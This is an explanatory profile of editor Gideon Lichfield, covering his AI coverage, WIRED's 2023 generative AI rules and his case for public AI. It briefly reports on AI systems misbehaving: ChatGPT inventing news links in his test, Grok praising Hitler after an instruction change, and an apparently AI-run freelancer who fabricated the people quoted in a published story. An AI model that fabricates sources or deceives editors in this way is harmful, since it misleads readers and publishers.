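# Gideon Lichfield on AI, technology journalism and democratic governance

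## Who is Gideon Lichfield, and how did he cover AI and the future as an editor?

Gideon Lichfield is a British journalist who ran two of the best-known American technology magazines, MIT Technology Review from 2017 to 2021 and WIRED from 2021 to 2023. He now writes Futurepolis, a Substack newsletter about reinventing democratic government. As an editor, he published reporting on the companies that build AI. Since leaving magazines, he has written about whether the public could own some of it and whether citizens could use it to be heard by their governments.

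Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces text, images or other material on request. A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots, trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language.

### Career

Lichfield studied physics and philosophy at Bristol University and the London School of Economics, according to *Gideon Lichfield*, a biography from the Ash Center, the Harvard research centre on democracy that made him a fellow. He then spent 16 years at The Economist, first writing about science and technology and later reporting from Mexico City, Moscow, Jerusalem and New York. He left in 2012 to become a founding editor of Quartz, a business news site, and took over MIT Technology Review in December 2017, according to MIT Technology Review's speaker biography, also titled *Gideon Lichfield*.

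His interest in democracy goes back to his New York posting. In *Gideon Lichfield on Fairness & Storytelling*, an interview on the podcast That Business of Meaning, he recalled that his beat there let him write widely about technology and society. While in that job he went to a meeting of the Open Government Partnership, where people from different countries compare ways to make government more transparent and participatory. He began to ask what people would build if they were inventing democracy today, and more than a decade later that question became his main work.

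On 2 March 2021, WIRED named Lichfield to replace Nicholas Thompson, who had left to run The Atlantic, and he was due to start on 22 March (Roush, 2021, *Wired names Lichfield its editorial director*). He stayed a little over two years and set the magazine's rules on generative AI. On 31 May 2023, he announced his departure in a memo to staff (Roush, 2023, *Wired EIC Lichfield is departing*). He was leaving because he wanted to work on "how societies can govern themselves peaceably and for the common good" in a time of fast technological change, geopolitical uncertainty and climate crisis, and because he missed doing journalism himself. He said he did not yet know what the new work would be.

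He offered to stay until mid-September unless a successor was ready sooner. Roush (2023), in *Wired hires Drummond as next editor in chief*, reported on 10 August that Wired had hired Katie Drummond, who came from Vice Media. She was to start on 28 August, according to TheWrap's *Katie Drummond Named Wired's Top Editor After Exit From Vice*.

Futurepolis began in 2024, according to the Ash Center. That October, Lichfield gave a talk under its name at FWD50, a Canadian conference on digital government. FWD50's programme entry, *A Map of the Future of Governance* (2024), presents citizens' assemblies, government procurement, disinformation and AI policy as parts of one movement that he was trying to map. That is a lot for one person to cover. Reletter's directory page, *Futurepolis*, lists the newsletter as weekly but counted only 31 issues after about two years.

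He has held two fellowships alongside this work. For 2024–25 he was a technology policy fellow at the University of California, Berkeley, in a group working on AI for public services, according to CITRIS's *Policy Lab announces new cohort of tech policy fellows*. He spent part of that time on the case for publicly owned AI, the subject of a Futurepolis post that the World Economic Forum republished as *Public AI infrastructure* (2025). For 2025–26 he was a policy fellow at the Ash Center, studying how to make ideas about democratic reform accessible to more people.

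Lichfield also co-founded BlueDot Media, a content agency, with Stuart Grudgings, a former Reuters bureau chief. It is separate from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. The agency hires working journalists to write white papers and essays for small and mid-sized technology companies. Its early clients included Cohere and Writer, which both sell AI to businesses, and it produced a white paper for Writer on the company's philosophy of AI. Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) thanked Lichfield for comments on *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, a paper from the research institute DemocracyNext, and gave his affiliations as Harvard and BlueDot Media.

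In MediaPost's *On The Frontier*, Lichfield said of the agency's work, "We're doing journalism," but conceded that the agency produces it for the people paying. Clients review the work and have the final say over it, which most editors would not call journalism. The work also means that he has taken money from AI companies while writing about who ought to own AI. His contributor's biography, Tech Policy Press' *Gideon Lichfield*, discloses this in general terms, listing technology companies among those he consults for, alongside pro-democracy organisations and media outlets. Cohere and Writer are small compared with the AI giants, so it is hard to know how the financial interest would influence him, if at all.

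### AI at MIT Technology Review

On his staff page at MIT Technology Review, Lichfield wrote that he wanted the magazine to lead on emerging technology, its effects and "the human choices that lie behind it". He gave it a new mission statement about making technology a greater force for good, moved it to themed print issues and started its first podcasts, if the career profile in The Org's *Gideon Lichfield* is right. (Profiles of that sort tend to be flattering.)

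His editor's letters are better evidence of his aims. In 2013, after a skilled data team had helped Barack Obama win re-election, MIT Technology Review ran the cover line "Big Data Will Save Politics". Five years later, Lichfield published an issue on the fear that technology would harm politics instead. In his letter for that issue, *Why the pessimists are winning, for now* (2018), he wrote that the technology firms had either failed to imagine that enemies of democracy would use their tools or assumed that truth would win anyway.

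Other writers did the reporting in that issue. Alex Howard wrote about campaigns that aim their messages at ever narrower groups of voters. Will Knight made a deepfake, a convincing fake video, and found that making one was becoming easy. Lisa-Maria Neudert, an expert on bots, expected that the automated Twitter accounts then posting stock propaganda would soon be able to simulate a conversation with an individual user. Within five years, any large language model could do this. Adam Piore reported that, contrary to the usual story of the "filter bubble", people meet more opposing views on the internet. In the opening essay, Zeynep Tufekci explained that this extra exposure doesn't help because online communities create a tribal outlook, which makes people less receptive to the other side.

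Lichfield concluded from Tufekci that blaming technology for democracy's troubles would be as wrong as hailing it as democracy's saviour had been. Fixing those troubles, he wrote, was "not solely, or even mainly, a technological challenge". He has held this view ever since, and put it more strongly in the podcast interview, where he called technology "always just a tool" and said that what matters is how people choose to use it and who has power over it.

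The stronger version is harder to defend, because the 2018 issue contains a counterexample. In it, Chris Horton reported from Taiwan on an online platform whose simple design rules led people towards consensus instead of division. If changing a website's rules changes how its users argue, some of the effect comes from the design, whatever the users intend. Lichfield could rightly answer that a design is also somebody's choice, but the people using the tool mostly don't get to make that choice. His letter is easier to reconcile with this than the interview is, because in the letter he accepts that technology can be part of the solution.

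Karen Hao did the magazine's best-known AI reporting under him. In February 2020 she published a profile of OpenAI, which would release ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory that promised to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work, for everyone's benefit. Hao spent three days at its office and conducted nearly three dozen interviews with current and former employees, collaborators, friends and outside experts. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarised her finding as a gap between what OpenAI professed in public and how it behaved in private. She found that competition and the need for money had eroded its founding ideals of openness and collaboration, and that the company was intent on protecting its image.

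Many of Hao's sources spoke anonymously, some for fear of retaliation, so readers had to take much of her reporting on trust. OpenAI was still a good choice of subject. Few people outside the field had heard of it in early 2020, and Hao treated it as an institution with money and interests, although a profile of its clever demonstrations would have been easier to get.

Ten months later, on 2 December 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, announced that the company had forced her out after a conflict over a research paper. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that the paper fell short of the company's standard for publication and that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions. Almost nobody arguing about this online had seen the paper. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington and one of its authors, gave MIT Technology Review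 a copy and asked the magazine not to publish the text. Two days after Gebru's announcement, Hao described the paper's contents in the magazine's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020).

The paper, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, was a critique of large language models on four grounds:

- Cost. The authors cited a 2019 estimate that training one model with neural architecture search, a method in which software tries out many designs, would emit as much carbon dioxide as five average American cars over their lifetimes (626,155 pounds). For BERT, the model behind Google's search engine, the estimate was 1,438 pounds, close to one return flight between New York and San Francisco.
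- Data. Text scraped from the internet contains abuse, under-represents people who are seldom online and lags behind changes in how people speak. The collections are also too large for anyone to check.
- Research effort. Companies earn money from models that manipulate language well, so work on smaller, carefully chosen data sets, or on systems that might really understand language, gets less attention.
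- Deception. Fluent text fools people, and errors can do harm. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them", and his arrest followed.

Dean objected that the authors had ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased, and had given Google only a day to review the draft. Hao reported that the draft had 128 references and did mention some of this research, though its authors thought the research insufficient. A Google researcher in Montreal also said that reviewers had always checked his own papers for sensitive disclosures, never for the quality of the literature review. Because Google declined to comment further, the article gives its side only through Dean's email and leans towards Gebru. The protest grew quickly. About 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 others had signed a letter when Hao wrote, and by 15 December over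 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed, according to a follow-up by MIT Technology Review (2020).

Some of the paper's warnings have held up better than others. Fluent but false text became a daily nuisance once chatbots were widely used. But in 2021 Google engineers, including Dean, calculated that the carbon figure for architecture search was about 88 times too high for the search Google had actually run. And the research that the authors feared was a diversion led to ChatGPT and the systems that followed. None of this counts against the article, which explained the substance of a dispute that readers had been following through tweets and leaked emails.

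Lichfield deserves some credit for these stories, since an editor-in-chief picks subjects, finds the money and stands behind reporters when a company complains, but Hao did the reporting. MIT Technology Review's list of ten pieces by Lichfield from September 2019 to March 2020 includes three on quantum computing and, judging by their titles, none mainly about AI. It also includes a report, written with Hao and Angela Chen, on the resignation of the MIT Media Lab's director over his ties to Jeffrey Epstein. Publishing that report took some courage because MIT owns the magazine.

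### The pandemic essay as a test of his forecasting

At the end of February 2020 Lichfield published a special issue on prediction. On 17 March he made a prediction of his own in the MIT Technology Review essay *We're not going back to normal*. While President Trump was still speaking of "several weeks of focused action", Lichfield wrote that social distancing would last far longer than a few weeks and would change some parts of life for good.

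He based the argument on a model that researchers at Imperial College London had released the day before. In the model, when weekly admissions to intensive care rise above a threshold, say 100, the country closes all schools and most universities, and every household cuts its contacts outside home, school and work by 75%. When admissions fall below 50, the country lifts those measures, though people with symptoms and their families still stay at home. Infections then climb again, and the restrictions return. In the simulation, a country spent about two months under restrictions for every month without them, and the cycle continued until there was a vaccine, which the researchers expected to take at least 18 months.

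Lichfield then considered the obvious alternatives. He argued that adding hospital beds would not be enough, because without distancing by the whole population, even the best package of isolation, quarantine and school closures would produce a peak of critically ill patients eight times what the American or British system could handle. A single shutdown of about five months would only delay the epidemic until winter. Tolerating more deaths by raising the threshold would give people little extra freedom, since restrictions would still be in place more than half the time.

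The model showed only what would happen if a government used that switch and nothing else changed, but Lichfield read it as a description of the coming year and a half. New Zealand instead closed its border, stamped out local transmission and, in June 2020, lifted nearly all domestic restrictions.

Lichfield's estimate of how long restrictions would last was close for Britain, the country the researchers had modelled in most detail. England went into lockdown on 23 March 2020 and dropped most of its legal restrictions sixteen months later, on 19 July 2021. Three national lockdowns took up somewhat more than a third of that time, and milder limits applied for most of the rest. Ministers, rather than an automatic trigger, decided when to tighten and loosen the rules. Timing varied among American states; California lifted most of its rules in June 2021, while Florida had lifted its limits on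 businesses in September 2020. The vaccine came in half the expected time, and Britain began its vaccination campaign on 8 December 2020, less than nine months after the essay. Restrictions still lasted about as long as Lichfield had said because vaccinating a whole population took many more months, and new variants arrived in the meantime.

His small near-term predictions, such as cinemas with half the seats removed and gyms that make people book ahead, came true within months. He had also imagined temperature scanners "everywhere". Temperature checks at the door did spread, but they soon faded. Britain's medicines regulator warned in July 2020 that such devices could not reliably detect the virus.

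A bolder forecast, the only one he introduced with "I predict", was that societies would restore social life by working out who was a disease risk and legally discriminating against those people. He suggested that nightclubs might one day ask for proof of immunity as they ask for proof of age. Nightclubs in England did so from 15 December 2021 until late January 2022, with a negative test as the alternative. Israel had started its "green pass" in February 2021. The European Union's certificate took effect that July, and New York City required proof of vaccination for indoor restaurants, gyms and theatres from August. This was a very good forecast for March 2020, nine months before any vaccine was available.

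His prediction about movement tracking was less accurate. He imagined passengers signing up to a service that tracked their phones and alerted the airline if they had been near infected people. The system that Apple and Google released in May 2020, which many Western countries adopted, worked in almost the opposite way. Phones exchanged anonymous Bluetooth signals, the system recorded no locations, and only the phone's owner received the warning. China did build something like what he described, with colour-coded health apps and a travel-history check that lasted until December 2022. His warning that governments could choose any criteria they liked for calling someone a risk also proved correct there. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red to stop them from protesting over frozen savings.

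Lichfield expected the poorest and weakest to suffer most and to be shut out of places open to everyone else. Death rates clearly support the first prediction. Between March and May 2020, the rate was 128 per 100,000 people in the most deprived parts of England and 59 in the least deprived, according to the Office for National Statistics. New York offers some evidence of the exclusion he expected. When its vaccination rule began, 28% of Black residents aged 18 to 44 had completed their vaccination, compared with 52% of white residents that age, so the rule, though neutral on paper, kept out a much larger share of Black residents in that age group.

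He was wrong about how long the changes would last. "This isn't a temporary disruption," he wrote. "It's the start of a completely different way of life." He thought people would come to accept health surveillance as they had accepted airport security, but they put up with it for only a year or so. New York dropped its vaccine checks in March 2022, and the European certificate expired in June 2023. The comparison with airports probably misled him. A government that relaxes airport security takes the blame for the next attack, whereas by 2022 most people had some immunity and politicians had more to gain from ending the checks than from keeping them. Working from home did last, but the essay hardly mentions it beyond the words "how we work". According to the Census Bureau, 5.7% of US workers worked mainly from home in 2019 and 13.8% did in 2023.

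Lichfield predicted what institutions would do under pressure better than he predicted what would last afterward. The essay is also hard to score strictly, because its only firm time horizon is the 18 months borrowed from Imperial, it gives no probabilities, and he hedges many of the details with "perhaps" or "one can imagine". He didn't hedge the claim that failed, which was about a new way of life.

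He next approached the same subject through fiction, editing *Make Shift* (MIT Press, 2021), an anthology in which science-fiction writers imagine the long-term effects of the pandemic. During a 2015 fellowship at Data & Society, a research institute, he had tried using speculative stories to explain complicated technology. He and the novelist Ruthanna Emrys are also judges of the Protopian Prize, a prize for stories about better forms of democracy and about AI that serves the public. In the podcast interview, he said he thinks such stories are worthwhile because people can't demand a system they have never been able to picture.

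## What did Lichfield decide about generative AI in journalism, and have his reasons held up?

### The CNET articles

Lichfield had been running WIRED for about 20 months when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. That month CNET, a technology news site, began publishing financial articles written by software under the byline "CNET Money Staff". The site Futurism exposed the practice in January 2023 and then found errors in one article. CNET audited all 77 articles and corrected 41, according to Engadget's *CNET had to correct most of its AI-written articles*.

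Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, said that a small number of the 41 articles needed substantial correction and that others had minor faults, such as vague wording or an incomplete company name. Some of the serious mistakes were basic. One article told savers that $10,000 at 3% interest would earn them $10,300 in a year, when the right answer is $300. CNET had said that its human editors checked the articles before they ran.

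The Associated Press, the American news agency, had already been using automation for nearly a decade (CBS News' *CNET's decision to write stories with AI backfires*). Older systems mostly slotted figures, such as a company's quarterly earnings, into sentences people had written in advance. A large language model composes the sentences itself, so it can go wrong in many more ways. CNET paused its tool in January and about five months later gave up using it to write stories, but kept it for jobs like organising large amounts of information (Engadget's *CNET's new guidelines for AI journalism met with union pushback*).

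Lichfield said WIRED's staff had been wondering about generative AI since ChatGPT came out, and he called the CNET affair "the accelerant" for a policy. He told Sara Goudarzi of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he wanted writers and editors to know what they could do, and readers to know what they were getting. He wrote the first draft of the policy, then his senior editors vetted it, the whole newsroom discussed it at a meeting, and the leadership of Condé Nast, WIRED's owner, reviewed it.

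### The rules of March 2023

WIRED published its generative AI policy around the start of March 2023. In Nieman Lab's *Wired tells readers what it will use generative AI for* (2023), Sarah Scire wrote that she had not seen an official AI policy from any other news outlet. WIRED amended the policy on 22 May, but the rules below are the ones Lichfield first published.

Lichfield's main rule, quoted at length in Roush's *How Wired plans to use, and not use, AI*, was that WIRED would not publish text written by AI. He made one exception, for stories whose whole point was that AI had written the text, and in those WIRED would disclose the AI use and flag any errors. The ban covered whole stories, editorial newsletters and even a few sentences of boilerplate. Marketing emails could contain AI text if WIRED disclosed it.

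His reasons were that the tools made errors and showed bias, that their prose was often dull, and that they might copy someone's words without the writer knowing. He also thought that professional writers should constantly be working out how to put complex ideas in their own words. If a writer handed in AI text without saying so, WIRED would treat it as tantamount to plagiarism.

Lichfield also banned editing by AI, a less obvious decision that his staff had debated. His example was cutting a 1,200-word story to 900 words. The software might introduce a mistake or change the meaning. Cutting also requires judging what is most relevant, original or entertaining in a piece, and he wrote that this takes an understanding of the subject and the readers that AI doesn't have.

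He was more relaxed about using AI for suggestions. Staff could ask it for headlines and social media posts, since WIRED's editors already considered many suggestions and would still approve the final choice. Staff could also ask it for story ideas, although WIRED's early tests had produced some false leads and some boring ones.

WIRED would not publish AI-generated images or video, because artists and image libraries such as Getty Images were suing the companies that make image generators. Lichfield specifically ruled out using AI images in place of stock photos, which publications license from archives. Many photographers rely on those sales, and he would not undercut them at least until AI companies found a way to pay the people whose work their tools depend on. Staff could still use image generators for brainstorming.

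Suppose a reporter is writing about gene editing and wants AI to help with four jobs:

- Summarising her interview transcripts. The ban applies to what WIRED publishes, so a summary that stays in her notes doesn't break it.
- Drafting a background paragraph on CRISPR, the best-known gene-editing technique. She can't do this. Lichfield used almost exactly this case to illustrate the ban. If she writes the paragraph herself and it runs long, she can't have AI trim it either.
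- Suggesting headlines. She can ask for twenty, and her editor picks one and checks it.
- Making an illustration. WIRED couldn't publish it under the March rules, though its staff could use a generator to try out ideas.

The transcript summary is arguably the riskiest of the four. A science editor can check a paragraph on CRISPR in a few minutes but will probably never see the interview transcript. If the summary drops a scientist's main caveat, the reporter may base the whole article on the mistake. A ban on publishing AI text does little to prevent this. The Open Notebook, a publication for science journalists, forbids contributors to put confidential material such as interview transcripts into generative tools, which protects sources and also happens to remove this risk.

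### Margaux Blanchard

WIRED accidentally broke the main rule in May 2025, almost two years after Lichfield left. A freelancer calling herself Margaux Blanchard pitched a feature about couples who marry in online spaces such as Minecraft. The editor liked the idea, the writer responded to feedback promptly and politely, and WIRED ran the story on 7 May, according to *How Wired got duped by an AI freelancer* (Roush, 2025).

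Blanchard couldn't supply the details that WIRED's payment system needed and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. An editor became suspicious and ran the story through two AI-detection tools, but both rated it as probably written by a human. WIRED became convinced that AI had fabricated the story only after looking more closely at the details and corresponding further with the writer. The article quoted several people who don't appear to exist. WIRED retracted it, and in August the magazine's management admitted that the piece hadn't had a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, both of which first-time contributors should generally get.

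WIRED was one of several victims. *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’*, Tobitt's report for the trade publication Press Gazette, lists Business Insider, SFGate and others that took down Blanchard's articles. One magazine editor, who was not taken in, turned down a vague pitch and made up an example of the sort of person a reporter might interview, to explain what the magazine wanted. Blanchard wrote back promising to interview the made-up person.

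Lichfield's threat to treat undisclosed AI text as plagiarism deters writers who have a reputation to lose, but it can do little when nobody identifiable is behind the byline. The detection tools also failed, so only calling the people quoted in the story could have stopped it. WIRED had a research desk that could have made those calls, but skipped the step. An hour of fact-checking would probably do more to enforce a ban on AI text than a stricter policy.

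### Which of his reasons still hold?

Of Lichfield's reasons, his claim that AI writing is dull has held up least well. WIRED's management wrote of the Blanchard pitch that "You couldn't make a better Wired pitch if you built it in a lab", and the finished story also got past an editor. Plenty of AI prose is still dull, but an editor can reject dull prose whether a person or an AI wrote it.

Errors are a better reason, though a weaker one than in 2023. Lichfield worried at first that he had been too conservative, but a small experiment reassured him. He asked ChatGPT which American cities a reporter should visit to study predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crime will happen. The list looked plausible, but when he asked for sources on when each city had started, ChatGPT gave him links to local news outlets, and every link was made up.

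Scire repeated the test with the same result. But when she put the questions to Microsoft's Bing, which combined OpenAI's technology with a web search, she got real links to real outlets. So the failure that had reassured Lichfield was already disappearing the week Scire wrote about it.

An answer with a working link can still be wrong. In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers that four AI assistants gave to questions about the news, and found a significant problem in 45% of them. Models have improved a lot since then, and working from a reporter's own notes is easier for them than answering questions about the news. A model may now make fewer errors in a background paragraph on CRISPR than a tired journalist would. Lichfield's argument from errors therefore supports careful checking in 2026, but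 it no longer supports a ban by itself.

Bias is harder to judge, because an editor can check every fact and still miss it. It also gets in through tools that aren't used to write articles. CNTI (2026), a working group on AI in journalism, gives the example of translation software that defaults to male doctors and female nurses. CNTI reviewed three peer-reviewed papers, which together covered 97 newsroom policies, and concluded that such policies are poorly equipped to deal with subtle bias in bought-in tools because they focus on the software's output. A ban on AI prose has the same weakness, because a reporter who writes every word herself may still be working from a mistranslated interview.

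Lichfield's case against using AI for editing also depends partly on how good the tools are. He said that AI couldn't understand the subject or the readership, but current models can cut a story to 900 words and give sensible grounds for each cut, whether or not that requires understanding. His objection still holds as a point about responsibility, though he didn't quite make it. If a cut turns out to be misleading, somebody at the magazine has to answer for it, and that person needs to have made the decision or at least examined it.

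Lichfield's worry about plagiarism combined two concerns. The first is that the software might accidentally copy existing text. That risk depends on the software, and editors can check for it. The second is that passing off AI text as one's own is dishonest, however good the text is. This is an argument for disclosure, because a magazine that openly labelled its AI paragraphs would not be deceiving anyone.

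The best reason for banning AI text is that writers need to find their own words. Reporters often discover that they haven't understood something when they try to explain it, and better software makes it easier to skip that step. The argument is strong for the main part of a story but weak for background the reporter has written many times, such as a standard paragraph on CRISPR.

His argument about photographers' pay has become stronger as the tools have improved, since a publication is more likely to replace a stock photograph with an AI image that looks good. In September 2023, Getty partly met the condition that he had said could change his mind, when it launched an image generator trained on its own library and promised contributors a share of the revenue. That share doesn't compensate artists whose pictures other companies took from the web without paying.

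### What other newsrooms did

In August 2023, AP published *Standards around generative AI*, in which Amanda Barrett wrote that staff could experiment with ChatGPT but not use it to create publishable content. This was close to WIRED's position. AP also told its journalists to treat anything from a generative tool as unvetted source material, and urged them not to put confidential information into one. Those two instructions are more useful than a ban on AI prose for a reporter with many transcripts to go through.

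The two organisations adopted similar rules on pictures for different reasons. AP sells news photographs as a record of what happened, so it barred staff from using AI to add or remove anything. Lichfield was concerned about lawsuits and photographers' incomes. If AI companies compensated artists, that would resolve his objection but not AP's.

Barrett said in a report carried by Fortune (2023) that she expected to revise the rules, and AP has since loosened them considerably. It first allowed trials in a few areas, including translating its English stories into Spanish, with a journalist editing the result (America's Newspapers' *AP updates guidance on generative AI standards*). By July 2026 its journalists could use AI for early research, transcription, translation and document summaries, and for help with grammar, headlines and story summaries, according to MediaPost's *AP Revises Its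 AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026). A journalist must review everything the AI produces, and AI may not replace original reporting, fact-checking or editorial judgment. AP now permits some of the editing help that Lichfield ruled out.

Most newsrooms have stayed closer to Lichfield's position. Those with AI policies mostly still ban generative AI for writing and making images, according to *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), a set of interviews in the Columbia Journalism Review. Axios creates no text with generative AI but uses it to suggest stronger headlines, much as WIRED proposed in 2023. The Reuters Institute describes AI writing as still "somewhat taboo" in its interview with Nick Lichtenberg, a Fortune journalist who defends his use of the tools (*A viral profile made him a lightning rod for journalism’s AI anxieties*).

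This agreement is weaker evidence for Lichfield's rules than it looks, because newsrooms read one another's policies. Tess Jeffers of the Wall Street Journal told CJR that WIRED's policy was among the few available when her paper wrote its first draft in 2023, and that her colleagues "were motivated by their work". An Oxford Internet Institute study of 52 newsrooms, which CJR covered, found "a surprising degree of uniformity" across twelve countries. Some of that uniformity must come from copying, which does show that Lichfield had influence. David Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, called WIRED's guidelines the best he had seen so far, though in early 2023 he can't have had many others to compare them with.

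Tav Klitgaard, who runs the Danish publisher Zetland, told CJR that he prefers principles because detailed rules go out of date quickly. He also doubts that anyone at Zetland ever looks at its policy. Parts of Lichfield's policy did go out of date quickly, but WIRED's contributors knew from its detailed rules whether they could ask ChatGPT for a paragraph on CRISPR. A freelancer couldn't work that out from a principle like "be accountable".

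### Chatbots and the business of news

Lichfield's later comments on AI and journalism are mostly about money. In his 2026 interview with That Business of Meaning, he said that people who get their information through ChatGPT are much less likely to visit a publication's website, and that much of the traffic publishers depend on "is going away already". He also saw an opening for new forms of journalism and new ways to pay for it, partly because AI can write code, which makes prototypes much easier to build and test.

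The Pew Research Center measured something close to the first claim. It tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025 and compared Google searches that produced an AI summary with searches that didn't. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and in 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary about 1% of the time.

That fits what Lichfield said, but it doesn't measure how many readers publishers have lost. Google tends to show summaries for questions with a short factual answer, and people might have clicked on fewer links for those questions anyway. The study also covered every kind of website, and it looked at Google's summaries rather than chatbots. Still, a gap that large is bad news for any publisher that earns advertising revenue from search visits.

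There are signs of the new forms he hopes for. Martin Schori, who used to run AI at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions and that no reader had emailed about it. Eileen O'Reilly of Axios would like AI to summarise transcripts of council and school board meetings that no reporter attends, so that a journalist can follow up on anything important. In December 2026 AP announced a commercial agreement to supply its news to users of Apple's Siri AI (AP (2026)).

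Of these, only the Apple deal clearly brings in money from outside, and AP has always made its money by selling news to other organisations. A local paper has far less to offer Apple. Lichfield said the experiments' success depends partly on whether people organise against the existing power structures. But cheap prototypes don't solve the main problem, because the expensive part of journalism is paying someone to go and find things out. The editor who caught Blanchard with a made-up interviewee told Tobitt that freelancers who can do good reported stories were getting harder to find, because there is so little money in it.

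## How does Lichfield think democracies should govern AI?

### Slow laws and powerful companies

Lichfield thinks democracies struggle with AI for two reasons. The first is that their institutions are old. He told That Business of Meaning that America's system of government predates railways and the telegraph, and that its legislators take ages to draft and pass laws and then rarely update them. AI makes everything else change faster, so laws fall further behind.

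The second reason is the power of a few companies. In *How America holds it all together*, a 2025 podcast from the venture capital firm Lux Capital, Lichfield described a future in which governments, businesses and civil society all rely on infrastructure from AI companies. Those companies would "call the shots about what gets built" and decide whether a model may produce hate speech or misinformation. Citizens and governments would lose some control over their own fates.

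Many others share this diagnosis. In *The AI power paradox*, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind and a guest on Lichfield's WIRED podcast in 2023, called the big technology firms "independent, sovereign actors" and doubted that governments could make rules at a reasonable pace. In 2026, Bill Gates was still calling leaders "way behind", according to IBTimes UK's *Bill Gates Warns No Government Is Prepared for AI Shift*.

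Britain shows how the two problems can make each other worse. Dunn (2026) reported in *The silent coup* that an act of parliament already contained text written by a large language model. Officials kept quiet about it, even when the Financial Times reported that the United Arab Emirates would be the first country to write laws with AI. AI drafting products rely on models from America and China. They might speed up a slow legislature, but they would also make it more dependent on the companies it is supposed to regulate.

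Lichfield's example of slow lawmaking is the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021 as a product-safety law that sorted uses of AI by risk. According to the website Neuron Makers, ChatGPT came out during the negotiations and forced lawmakers to rewrite it hurriedly to cover general-purpose models. The EU's institutions reached a deal in December 2023, and the Act came into force in August 2024, more than three years after the Commission proposed it.

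He then said the same thing was about to happen with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, because he didn't think the Act contained any concept of them. He was partly right, since the Act has no rules written specifically for agents. But when the Commission decides whether a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk", the criteria include how autonomous the model is and what tools it can use. The Commission can also adjust the computing threshold for that category and add to the list of high-risk uses without reopening the whole law.

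The Act's rules for many high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them by up to 16 months, largely because the technical standards that companies needed weren't ready. Politicians had already agreed on the law, so faster lawmaking wouldn't have helped with this delay.

American states have moved faster than Lichfield's account suggests. California's SB 53 was introduced and signed in 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). California's law also requires a state agency to recommend updates every year, which is close to what Lichfield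 says legislatures fail to do.

The states acted quickly partly because they left the hardest question, what counts as safe, mostly to the companies. Each developer writes its own safety framework, and the state mainly checks that the developer publishes and follows it. This keeps the law from going out of date when AI agents arrive. But Lichfield's two complaints are hard to fix together, because a legislature that wants to decide what counts as safe itself needs more time.

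### The argument for public AI

His answer to corporate power is public AI. He set it out in February 2025, the week before a global AI summit in Paris, in Futurepolis' *So what, kinda like a bridge, but for AI*. He asked readers to imagine a whole parallel system of AI technology that governments build and own. (He later added a note that it needn't be only governments.)

The post begins by describing how infrastructure usually develops. A company builds a railway or a power network, but only where it pays, so access is patchy and prices may be high. Eventually the government recognises that everyone needs the service and intervenes with subsidies, regulation, a break-up or nationalisation. But digital services spread almost everywhere before governments react, and they often start out free, so there is no obvious gap for the state to fill.

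Lichfield still finds many faults in privately owned AI. He argues that companies let a service get worse once they dominate a market, and make it hard for users to leave. They race to build the biggest models, collecting copyrighted or junk data in the process. They would rather make products for everybody than tools for particular social problems, and they serve English speakers best. They say little about how they train their models. Some are rich enough to make governments do what they want, and their data centres add to climate change.

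Lichfield also warned that a company may relax its rules on hate speech whenever that suits its business. The warning was sound. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI changed the instructions for its chatbot Grok, which then praised Hitler in public posts before the company stepped in. Lichfield's claim that a model's answers in other languages are "just translations" is weaker. Models learn from text in many languages and don't simply compose in English and translate, though the dominance of English skews what they learn.

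Lichfield argues that regulation alone is not enough, because a water company or a bridge fails in ways everybody recognises, while AI can take many forms and serve many purposes. This is too pessimistic about regulation. A law can cover a particular use of AI instead of the whole technology, and a hiring tool that rejects women has failed in a recognisable way. His argument also creates a problem for his own proposal, because if nobody can say in advance what bad AI looks like, nobody can write a mandate for good public AI either. His best reply would be that an owner can correct mistakes as they appear, while a regulator has to write the rule first.

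Lichfield thinks open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, take power away from the big companies and let more people build AI products, but don't make those products any better for the public. He wrote that consulting citizens about AI is "great" but works only if companies, funders and regulators are willing to listen. Public AI likewise needs a willing government.

The system he describes has four parts:

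- Data centres where public bodies, researchers and small businesses can train and run models.
- Training data that anyone can use, free of junk and of material taken from copyright holders, and suited to particular cultures or jobs such as climate modelling.
- Models that are open all the way through, including the data and the training process, with "democratic values built in".
- Standards, goals and ways of governing the whole thing.

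Other supporters define it more broadly. *Policy 101*, a primer by Schneier, Hubbard and Nazir from the Harvard centre where Lichfield was later a fellow, includes utility-style regulation of private AI companies. That is a better design because, even if a public version existed, most people would go on using private AI, and someone would still have to deal with the harm it did.

### A BBC, a CERN or a supermarket?

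Lichfield admits that public AI has no good historical parallel. Governments have usually filled gaps in private networks, and this would be more like building a second railway beside the first. So he offers several comparisons, each for a different part of the idea:

- The BBC, or PBS in America, explains the values. A public broadcaster has a duty to support a healthy civic life, and public AI could have one too.
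- CERN, the European physics laboratory, explains the pooling of money for research that no single country could afford. He pairs it with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which pays for work that companies may have no commercial reason to do. His examples include models for public health and affordable housing.
- The post office explains guaranteed access. Chatbots are free or cheap now, but a new owner can change a service overnight, as happened to Twitter.
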